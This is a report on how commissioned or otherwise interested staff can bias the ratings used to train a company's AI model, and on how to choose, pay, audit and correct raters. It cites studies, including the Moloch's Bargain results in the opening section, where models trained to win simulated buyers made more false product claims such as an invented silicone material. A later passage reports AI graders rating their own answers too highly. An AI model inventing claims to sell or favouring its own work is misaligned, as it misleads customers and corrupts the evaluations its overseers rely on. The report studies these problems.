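*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) came closest to training a sales assistant on a commercial goal. El and Zou had two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters, write sales pitches for electronic products listed on Amazon. Another language model played 20 buyers with different personalities, who chose between two pitches for the same product. El and Zou then trained the pitch-writing models by one of two methods. One taught the model to imitate the pitches that most buyers preferred, and the other also trained it to predict what the buyers would think of each pitch. An automated checker then compared pitches for 1,024 new products with the original product descriptions and flagged false or contradictory claims.

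The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The detailed results don't support that pairing, because the two figures come from different training methods.

| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model (percentage points above 50%) | Pitches with misrepresentation, before | After | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
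| Llama, with buyers' thoughts | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, with buyers' thoughts | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The 6.3% rise in sales and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation come from different versions of the Llama model. The version that learned only from preferred pitches had the 6.3% rise in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The version that also learned from the buyers' thoughts had the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, and its win rate rose by 5.93 points. "Sales" is a loose term, since nobody bought anything. The figure is how far above 50% the trained model's pitches scored in head-to-head choices by simulated buyers.

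The relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. For Llama, the 14.0% increase is from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the checker three times on each model, and this difference is within the variation between runs. Two of the three runs on the untrained model gave 2.54%, as did two of the three on the trained one. Qwen's increase is clearer, but its pitches hardly became more popular, so it is a poor example of a model gaining sales by becoming less honest.

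Other results in the study support the general finding. El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers described by age, income and education, and misrepresentation rose in all four combinations of model and method. The largest rise, from 2.44% to 3.58%, was much larger than the variation between runs. Real people also preferred one trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices. The models became less accurate despite instructions to stick to the facts. In one case, the untrained model's pitch for a watch cover left out the material, while a trained model's pitch said it was silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

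Simulated customers made the choices in this study, so it isn't evidence about staff loyalty. It concerns favouring the pitch most likely to sell, which a sales team might also do when rating answers. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch an invented detail. A salesperson who knows the products could, and might mark the silicone claim down at once. But that salesperson would find nothing false in answer B, which calls the $50 plan a great choice for working from home.

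## Choosing raters and protecting their independence

It is easier to keep a commission from affecting ratings than to remove its effect later, so a company should decide who rates what before the work begins. A salesperson may be the best person to catch an invented product detail but should not be the one to judge whether a couple need the $50 plan. Nobody appears to have tested rules for this choice on people who rate AI answers. But researchers have tested several of the likely rules on auditors and advisers, and others have worked out mathematically what happens when raters exaggerate on purpose.

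### Which questions staff can rate

Staff can rate whether an answer is accurate and follows company policy, because a colleague can check their verdict against a document. If a support agent marks a promised refund as contrary to the terms, anyone can look up the clause. A personal stake can still distort such a verdict, but other people can find the error. Coyne's advice to split the rating into separate questions helps because raters asked only which answer is better will mix in their views on what the customer ought to buy.

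People who gain nothing from the answer should judge whether it served the customer. For the customer who is owed $50, much of that judgment takes only a quick look at the billing records to see whether the money arrived. For the couple choosing a plan, an independent rater who knows the household's usage and both prices can compare the two answers. Customers should still judge how an answer felt.

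Independent raters are hard to find among a company's staff because in most companies every reporting line ends with somebody who answers for revenue. Strictly speaking, no employee is independent on a question where the company gains what the customer loses. A payroll clerk has a much weaker stake in the $50 plan than a salesperson does, and may be the best rater a small company can get. The company should label those ratings as coming from salaried staff, not independent raters.

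At an assumed $40 an hour, it would cost the broadband company $24,000 to have three outsiders rate each of 2,000 preference pairs about plans, refunds and faults. The work would take 600 hours at six minutes a rating, which is roughly the pace of Airbnb's support agents.

Outside raters also don't know the company's terms or its routers. Staff can write a fact sheet for each type of question, but a fact sheet can be as slanted as a rating. One that lists everything the $50 plan offers but omits how little capacity a video call needs would steer even a rater with no stake in the company. A network engineer and someone who handles complaints should therefore both approve each fact sheet.

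Confidentiality is the third drawback of using outside raters. They need to know how much the couple use their connection, but not their name or street, and removing personal details from 2,000 conversations takes time. The company could invent customers instead, but whoever invents them would also decide which problems the raters see. Customers who rate their own conversations need no new access to anyone's data. It is better to ask them after their next bill than straight after the chat, even though the company has to wait a month and gets fewer replies.

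### Who assigns and pays the raters

An outside rating firm also has a stake in the results, because it wants the company to renew its contract. If the sales director chooses and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to avoid ratings that the director dislikes. The best evidence on how to end this dependence comes from research on industrial pollution in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

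Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably stopped taking them. The system did have safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report.

Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' reports by sending staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

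The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

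False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

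Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor next year, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the work. Paying auditors for accuracy has some separate evidence behind it, because the pollution they reported rose sharply when it began. But it began for all auditors at the same time, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

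The broadband company could copy most of this. It could move the rating budget to a compliance officer or a board committee, and have software assign pairs at random so that no manager picks who rates answers about their own product. It could also pay raters a flat hourly rate and have a second rater repeat one rating in five, which would add $4,800 to the cost of the 6,000 ratings above. Flat pay can be expensive if it has to be high enough to get careful work. In Gujarat, the fee was nearly twice the usual price, not counting the cost of the colleges' visits.

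The company shouldn't expect an 80% improvement, because many of the auditors were apparently making up numbers, and the risk of being caught deters lying but not sincere bias. Flat pay may not help much either if raters still see the sales team as their client, since the flat-fee agents in Moore's valuation experiments were still biased towards their clients. The company also can't check a rating the way an engineering college can check an auditor's reading, by measuring the same chimney again, because no instrument measures whether the couple got good advice.

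Paying raters for accuracy suits only questions with an answer on record, such as whether a price is correct. For a question such as which plan to choose, the company would have to write the "right" answer itself, so it would be paying independent raters to agree with it.

### What raters are told

Every rater should receive the same written question, the same facts and a warning that someone may repeat their work. Raters shouldn't learn which model wrote which answer or which model the company hopes will win. Someone outside sales and product management should approve the instructions, although this delays the work by a few days.

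An easier option is to have raters declare their conflicts and carry on, but several experiments on advisers suggest that this could make the ratings worse. The idea is that the salesperson ticks a box saying "I earn commission on this plan", the company keeps the benefit of the salesperson's knowledge, and whoever uses the ratings can make allowances.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describe two ways disclosure can backfire. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating because they have given fair warning. Meanwhile, listeners discount the advice too little.

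To test this, the researchers asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a distance, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value. Advisers examined the jars closely and gave the estimators written suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. In half of the groups where the adviser had this conflict of interest, a note in large type directly below the suggestion explained how the adviser was paid. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages.

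| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which it exceeded the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. The jars, which held $18.16 on average, were a poor test in one respect. People without a conflict tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the truth.

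A second experiment avoided this by using houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers had better information, and each stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and copied out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,000.

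Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up better than its effect on the people they advise. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) reported further experiments on advisers' exaggeration and sense of moral licence in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. FORRT's online record of replications lists one direct replication of that work, by Sah in 2019, and marks it as successful. But Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners less accurate or led them to discount the advice more.

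The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let investors decide whether to invest at all, so an adviser who seemed biased could end up with nothing. Disclosure then neither increased the advisers' bias nor reduced it enough to solve the problem. When investors could also pay to have an adviser punished for bad advice, disclosure and the threat of punishment together reduced the bias markedly. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

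Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the results that favour disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection applies strongly to staff raters, whose bias is probably sincere most of the time. Raters also have no reputation with customers, who never learn their names.

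Raters also differ from advisers in that their disclosure goes to a training process rather than a person. Ticking a box to declare a conflict has no effect on standard training unless someone writes code to use it, and nobody knows how large a discount to apply. Raters may still assume that somebody is correcting for their bias. Nobody has tested whether ticking the box would make them more biased, but it gives no protection by itself. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. For a rating team, that means giving the pair of responses to someone else when a rater declares a conflict.

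### When a rater must step aside

Disclosure seems to work much better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers who knew the number of filled dots in a large grid to help a partner estimate it. The partner could see only a small corner of the grid. The partner earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the correct number, while the adviser earned most if the estimate was at least 100 too high.

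When advisers could not avoid this conflict, having to disclose it again made their advice worse. Their advice averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for their partner's accuracy instead. When their choice stayed secret, 63% took the conflicted pay, but only 33% did when they had to reveal it. Advice in this experiment averaged 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 without.

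A third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. Of the alumni, 39% accepted the conflict when it stayed secret, 16% when they had to disclose it and 23% when they could decide whether to disclose it. In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

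These results support letting any rater decline a question and recording when they do. The company shouldn't make declining as costly as it was for Sah and Loewenstein's advisers. If it pays per rating, it should assign other pairs to raters who decline.

It isn't enough to let raters decide for themselves when to step aside, because those who most need to may feel sure they are fair. The company's list of conflicts for each type of question can settle the clear cases. A rater should step aside when their pay, target or reputation depends on which answer wins, or when they report to someone in that position. A salesperson who moves to a salaried job should probably stay off questions about plans for a while, since the habit of arguing for them continues after the commissions stop. A year seems reasonable, but no experiment has measured how long the habit lasts.

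The rule can exclude everyone with first-hand knowledge. For example, if only three engineers understand the router's fault and all three designed the router, none of them can choose between the answers. They can still describe the fault in writing, answer the raters' questions and correct factual errors.

### When a rater exaggerates

Some conflicts won't be on the list, so it helps if a single rater can't change the result much. Suppose five people score an answer from 0 to 10. Four give it 4, 4, 5 and 5. The fifth, a salesperson, believes it deserves 7 but reports 10 to raise the mean. The mean is then 5.6 instead of the 5.0 that an honest 7 would have given.

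The median, the middle score when all five are in order, is 5 whether the salesperson reports 7 or 10, so the salesperson gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median protects the result only while interested raters are a minority. If three salespeople rate the answer with two colleagues who give it 4 and 5, the median is whatever score the salespeople agree on. It is 7 if they report their real opinion and 10 if they all report 10. The mean would be 7.8 if they all report 10, so the median distorts the result more than the mean once interested raters are in the majority.

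The median also doesn't correct a bias that the rater sincerely holds. Before spending years selling the plan, the salesperson might have given the answer a 4. The five scores would then have been 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, with a median of 4. The salesperson's sincere 7 raises the median to 5.

For a preference pair, where each rater picks A or B, the median is the majority vote. In the earlier figures, users choose the upselling answer 40% of the time and interested staff choose it 70% of the time. If three users vote independently on each pair, the upselling answer wins on 35% of pairs. If an interested rater replaces one of the users, it wins on 50%. One sincere but biased rater in three is enough to erase the users' preference for the plain answer. A majority vote also needs at least three ratings per pair, which triples the cost for a company that now collects one.

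#### The price of making training cheat-proof

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same problem for a whole training process. They call a process strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. They examined two existing methods for combining different raters' preferences, and both fail this test. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, ruin the assistant for everyone else. The rater does this by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, which gives them far too much influence over the features that matter.

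Preventing all such tricks can make the assistant much less beneficial to the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the benefit that the best possible assistant would give them. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. If the method always follows one of five raters, the other four may get nothing they want. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

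As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median across raters for each feature, and then chooses the assistant that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in those estimates. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the most they can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings each one gives, so halving it takes four times as many ratings per rater.

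The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. An answer's value must be a simple weighted sum of known features, and the company must be able to adjust the assistant on each feature independently. The method also assumes that the raters represent the people the assistant is meant to serve. If the raters are five salespeople, the method will protect them from one another, but the resulting assistant will still reflect what salespeople like.

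#### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, would have the company compare raters with customers. In each round, raters state how likely it is that one answer is preferable to the other. The company later learns which answer customers actually preferred, and updates each rater's weight $w$:

$$w_{\text{next}} = w\,(1-\alpha E)$$

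Here $E$ is the average squared gap between the rater's stated probabilities and the outcomes, which count as 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights fall. Suppose a rater correctly believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer answer A. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared gap of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2$, or 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula for $\alpha$ gives about 0.12, and a rater who always exaggerates like this ends up with about a third of the honest rater's weight.

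They also proved that the median can fail in their setting, because their raters want influence for its own sake. If only the median counts, raters do best by guessing what it will be, and they can all settle on a number that none of them believes.

Accuracy weights can reduce the influence of a sincere but mistaken rater, which the median can't do. The correction depends entirely on the customers' data, though, and customers may prefer a long, warm explanation to the $50 they are owed. If the company counts a sale as proof that the customer liked the answer, salespeople's ratings will gain weight. When all raters share the same bias, they lose weight at the same rate and the combined rating doesn't change. Hao and Duan tested the scheme only in simulations, with randomly generated preferences for both raters and customers.

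None of these schemes is ready for a mid-sized company to rely on. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists incentive guarantees and resistance to strategic manipulation as unsolved. Most staff raters aren't calculating how to manipulate a reward model, so a company will gain more by removing raters with a conflict of interest than by improving how it combines their votes.

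### A specimen set of rules

The rules below are for the broadband company with 2,000 pairs about plans, refunds and faults. A rule is labelled "tested" if researchers tried it in an experiment in another field, "inferred" if it follows from related evidence or a calculation, and "untested" if it rests on argument alone. The company should add anything the law requires.

| Rule | Main cost | Support |
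|---|---|---|
| Staff rate accuracy and policy, one question at a time | More questions per answer | Inferred from how product testers use employees |
| Outsiders judge whether the answer served the user, with three ratings per pair | $24,000, fact sheets and the removal of personal details | Inferred from experiments on partisan roles |
| Customers say after their next bill whether the answer helped | A month's delay and fewer replies | Untested |
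| Software assigns pairs at random, and a budget outside sales and product pays a flat rate | Managers lose control, and careful work may need higher pay | Tested on pollution auditors, as part of a package |
| A second rater repeats one rating in five, unannounced | $4,800 | Tested in the same package |
| Bonuses for accuracy apply only where a document settles the answer | The bonus, and someone to check the documents | The bonus is tested in the same package; the restriction is untested |
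| Someone outside sales and product approves instructions and fact sheets | A few days' delay | Untested |
| A rater with a listed conflict steps aside and may supply facts in writing | Loss of expert judgment | Inferred from the disclosure experiments |
| Any rater may decline a question, on the record and without losing pay | Some reassignment | Declining is tested on advisers; protecting their pay is untested |
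| Former salespeople stay off plan questions for a year | Fewer knowledgeable raters | Untested |

If $24,000 is too much, the company should cut the number of pairs before it gives up on outside raters. Three ratings on each of 400 pairs would cost $4,800. The company can leave the remaining pairs about plans out of the training data and use the fixed table of plans instead.

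## Checking the ratings for bias and repairing them

Many companies will worry about conflicts of interest only after collecting thousands of ratings. If the broadband company kept the right records, it can still find out whether its salespeople favoured the $50 plan, and it can often repair the ratings if they did. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of staff ratings. The methods come from research on raters with no commission at stake: crowdworkers, outside experts and AI models that grade answers.

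### Records to keep for every rating

An auditor needs to know who gave each rating, what that person's job was, and how the company paid them at the time. The record of each rating should also contain the date, the version of the instructions and fact sheet that the rater saw, the customer's question, and both answers in full. A code can replace the rater's name, with someone outside sales holding the key.

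The date of each rating matters because incentives change. If the company raised the commission on the $50 plan in March, an auditor can compare the same salespeople's ratings before and after. The rejected answer matters as much as the chosen one, because choosing an upselling answer over a rude one is little evidence of bias. If the company used planted pairs, which have a known right answer, it should record those too. The checklist in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) covers how the organisers chose such items, how often they appeared, and what score got a rater excluded.

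Companies often keep only the average of the ratings and discard the individual ones, which makes an audit impossible. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) checked 13 public resources for ratings of the same items by two identifiable groups of raters, and found that few published them. One release of a well-known dataset contained only an average score for each text.

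With full records, the broadband company can also check whether its assistant's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received. Outsiders can't check this for AI companies' models because the companies keep this work private, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Why agreement among raters doesn't clear them

Narayanan's main result shows that agreement among raters, the usual check on ratings, can prove little. SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Both panels were consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the two panels' averages were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072 on the four qualities they rated.

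The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which news article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it. The crowdworkers were consistently responding to something that didn't help to compare the systems. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or show that the experts were right, and the experts could agree more easily because they saw one another's scores before a second round. Still, a company that had hired only the crowdworkers would have seen good agreement and no sign of a problem.

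Salespeople who share a bonus scheme may agree because it biases them all in the same direction, which is also why averaging their ratings doesn't remove the bias. Each of them could also pass a consistency check like Airbnb's. Training a model to predict their ratings accurately doesn't show that the ratings are unbiased either, although some of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regard ratings as valid if they can train an accurate model on them.

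Low agreement between raters can be misleading too. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had 124 crowdworkers score conversations about films on 18 qualities. On a simple measure, reliability was zero for all but one quality, largely because some raters were strict and others lenient. After the researchers adjusted for each rater's strictness, the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem, because even a strict rater has to pick one of the two answers.

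### Four groups rate the same pairs

To separate the effect of a stake from the effect of knowledge, the company can have four groups rate the same pairs:

- interested staff, such as salespeople on commission;
- uninvolved staff with similar training but no stake in the answer;
- outsiders who have read a fact sheet;
- customers.

Every rater should get the same question and instructions, with the two answers in random order. Some pairs should contain one answer that favours the company and one that doesn't. Other pairs, such as two explanations of how to restart a router, should have no commercial difference, so that the auditor can see whether the groups also disagree about ordinary quality.

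The likely cause of a gap in answers depends on which groups are compared. Interested and uninvolved staff know roughly the same things, so a gap between them suggests that having a stake affected the answers. Uninvolved staff and outsiders differ mainly in their loyalty to the company and in knowledge of whatever the fact sheet leaves out. Outsiders and customers differ in what they know and in whether the problem is their own. The percentages below are invented to show how an auditor might read the results. They give the share of each group that chose the answer favouring the company.

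| Interested staff | Uninvolved staff | Informed outsiders | Customers | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 45% | 44% | 43% | A personal stake |
| 60% | 60% | 44% | 43% | Loyalty, training, or a fact missing from the fact sheet |
| 60% | 59% | 60% | 43% | Knowledge that customers lack |
| 44% | 45% | 44% | 60% | Something customers like that doesn't serve them, or a need the others missed |

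If both staff groups differ from the outsiders, the auditor can ask staff for the facts behind their choices, add the accurate ones to the fact sheet, and have new outsiders rate the pairs to see whether the gap disappears.

Outside raters can't replace customers in this test. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations that users and outside raters had scored very differently. The outside raters had sometimes missed signs of dissatisfaction, such as when a reply was impolite or out of date. Letting the raters discuss and revise their scores brought those scores closer to the users' but did little to make the raters prefer the same conversations as the users.

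The comparison has two weaknesses. If slanted instructions push all four groups in the same direction, the groups will agree and the comparison won't reveal the bias. It also can't rule out that salespeople already believed in larger plans when they took the job. To settle that, the company could suspend the commission for a randomly chosen half of the sales team, with fair compensation, before both halves rate new pairs.

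#### The regression and how to read it

Simple percentages are enough for a first look. A regression does the same job while allowing for the fact that some pairs contain a much better answer than others and that some people have unusual tastes. Call the answers in each pair 1 and 2, whichever side of the screen they appear on. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$ picks answer 1 in pair $i$, then

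$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = q_i + (\beta + \gamma_g + v_j)\,x_i$$

Here the answer type $x_i$ is 1 if only answer 1 favours the company, -1 if only answer 2 does, and 0 otherwise. The term $q_i$ covers everything else that makes answer 1 better or worse, such as clear writing. Uninvolved staff lean towards the company-favouring answer by $\beta$ on average, group $g$ leans by a further $\gamma_g$, and rater $j$ differs from their group's average by $v_j$.

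The number to look at is $\gamma_g$ for interested staff, which measures how much more they lean toward company-favouring answers than uninvolved staff do. If uninvolved staff pick the company-favouring answer 45% of the time and interested staff 55%, $\gamma_g$ is about 0.40, which means interested staff have about 1.5 times the odds of picking that answer. If $\gamma_g$ is zero, the two groups lean equally, which may mean that neither is biased or that both are. A negative value means that interested staff favour the customer more than their colleagues do.

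The model needs the term $q_i$ even though every group rates the same pairs. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a model benefits from that shared design only if it has a term for each individual question. Terms for broad groups of questions alone do little to make the comparison more precise.

Rater groups can also differ on some content and agree on the rest, so a single average may hide the gap. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applies a related model to ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one of them, the chatbot replied cheerfully to a remark about a lynching tree. Among the American raters of that conversation, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe. The broadband company should therefore estimate $\gamma_g$ separately for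 plans, refunds and faults.

If raters score single answers instead of choosing between two, the auditor also needs an outside measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores to test whether AI models that grade answers favour their own. A model may give its own answers high scores because they are good, so the paper's regression predicts each score from the average human score for the same answer, the grader's general leniency, and whether the grader wrote the answer. On 5,364 answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own work higher than its quality justified, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower.

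In its audit, the company would use the independent raters' scores as the measure of quality. If their fact sheet favours the $50 plan, the regression will make the salespeople look fairer than they are.

#### How many ratings it takes

The company should do this calculation before it pays anyone, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of AI models. Suppose it wants to be able to detect a gap between 55% and 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a gap where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of independent ratings needed in each group is

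$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With $p_1 = 0.55$ and $p_2 = 0.45$, the answer is about 390. A gap as wide as 70% against 40% would need only about 40.

The earlier correction for correlated ratings also applies to ratings by the same person. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.05, the company needs $1 + 19 \times 0.05$, or 1.95, times as many ratings as it would if the judgments were independent. That is about 760 ratings from 38 raters in each group. The 0.05 is an assumption, and a short pilot would give a better figure. The correction can be much larger when many results share a source. *AMEL* (2026), a study of AI graders, had 8,387 bias scores on 63 test items and estimated that they carried only as much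 information as about 870 independent scores.

Asking a few salespeople to rate more pairs doesn't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.05 between one person's ratings, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than 20 independent ratings. A sales team of 15 could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 300, short of the required 390. It could still reveal a larger gap, but the lack of a significant result from a small team isn't proof of fairness.

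With 76 pairs and ten ratings per pair from every group, the whole comparison would take 3,040 ratings and cost $12,160 at the earlier rate of $4 a rating. The company should decide in advance that its main test will compare interested staff with uninvolved staff. If it wants to test three comparisons and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the basic requirement rises from 390 to about 520 ratings per group.

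The result will still be imprecise. If the true percentages are 55 and 45, a typical 95% confidence interval for $\gamma_g$ would run from about 0.12 to 0.68. The company could conclude that its salespeople lean towards the $50 plan, but not whether the lean is slight or severe.

### Planted pairs for upselling, refunds and defects

Planted pairs are an easier check because the company already knows the right answer, but they work only when a document can settle which answer is right. In the couple's question about plans, Answer B recommended the $50 plan and was entirely true, so the planted version has to add a false statement.

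| Case | Fact on file | Answer a fair rater should reject | Twin where the rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upselling | The household never uses more than 60 megabits per second and wants the cheapest plan that will do | "You need the $50 plan for video calls" | The household often uses 300 megabits |
| Owed refund | The customer gave the required notice, and the company still charged $50 | An explanation of billing cycles and advice to wait | The customer gave notice too late, and the terms allow the charge |
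| Known defect | The engineers' notice matches the customer's router and symptoms | Advice to move the router and buy a booster | The router has no fault, and the signal is weak in one distant room |

The twins change the facts of a case to show whether a rater is judging it or following a habit. Someone who always chooses the refund will pass every test in which the company owes one. Suppose a salesperson gets 14 of 20 pairs right when the right answer costs the company money, and 19 of 20 when it earns the company money. A careless rater would make about as many mistakes on both kinds. Chance could explain the difference for one person, but ten salespeople with the same record would be strong evidence of bias in the company's favour.

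Honest raters fail such tests too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed data in which people rated how harmful prompts were, including near-equivalent prompts that should have received similar ratings. In 17% of 281 comparisons, one person's ratings of two such prompts were too far apart. The rate was 5% for one pair of prompts and 24% for another. The company should therefore compare salespeople with uninvolved staff on the same planted pairs rather than expect perfect scores.

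*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of planted items should be the square root of the number of ratings a person gives. That means 20 planted items for someone who rates 400 pairs but only four or five for someone who rates 20 pairs, which is too few to judge an individual. Reusing a small set doesn't help, because raters start to recognise the items.

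Staff talk to each other and know the company's usual cases, so they may spot planted pairs sooner than strangers would. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that raters can collude against such checks. The company should build its planted pairs from real conversations, changing the names, amounts and wording, and retire them after a few uses.

Technical details can also give planted items away. After a test on workers with a suspicious record, *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) recommends checking that a file's metadata doesn't reveal the expected answer. Its redesigned planted items led to the rejection of 38.8% of submissions. The remaining participants passed a second, hidden set 97.5% of the time. The second set is worth copying, because raters who were kept for passing the first set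 will naturally score well on that set.

Planted pairs can expose bias but can't rule it out, because they need a known right answer and close cases don't have one. A salesperson may reject a false statement about video calls every time and still prefer the $50 plan whenever the case is close.

### Finding patterns nobody suspected

The four-group test and the planted pairs both require the company to know which bias it is looking for. Raters may also favour something nobody thought to test, such as answers that mention a loyalty scheme. Two recent methods search the ratings for such patterns and describe them in ordinary language.

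#### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, inferring a short list of principles from the ratings.

For each pair of answers, a language model proposes principles that could explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then labels which answer in each pair each remaining principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant to that pair. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the raters' choices and ranks the others by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong. The final test is how well a language model can reproduce the ratings from the resulting list alone.

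The method recovered rules that the researchers had hidden in artificial data, including a preference for cats over dogs. A harder test used human ratings with every label reversed, so the right principles contradicted what a language model would normally prefer. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A weak model may therefore fail to confirm a principle that describes the ratings correctly.

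Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in about 13,000 public ratings. In two of the three datasets, the rule of choosing the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the raters' choices. Few raters would say they follow such a rule, and probably none followed it on purpose.

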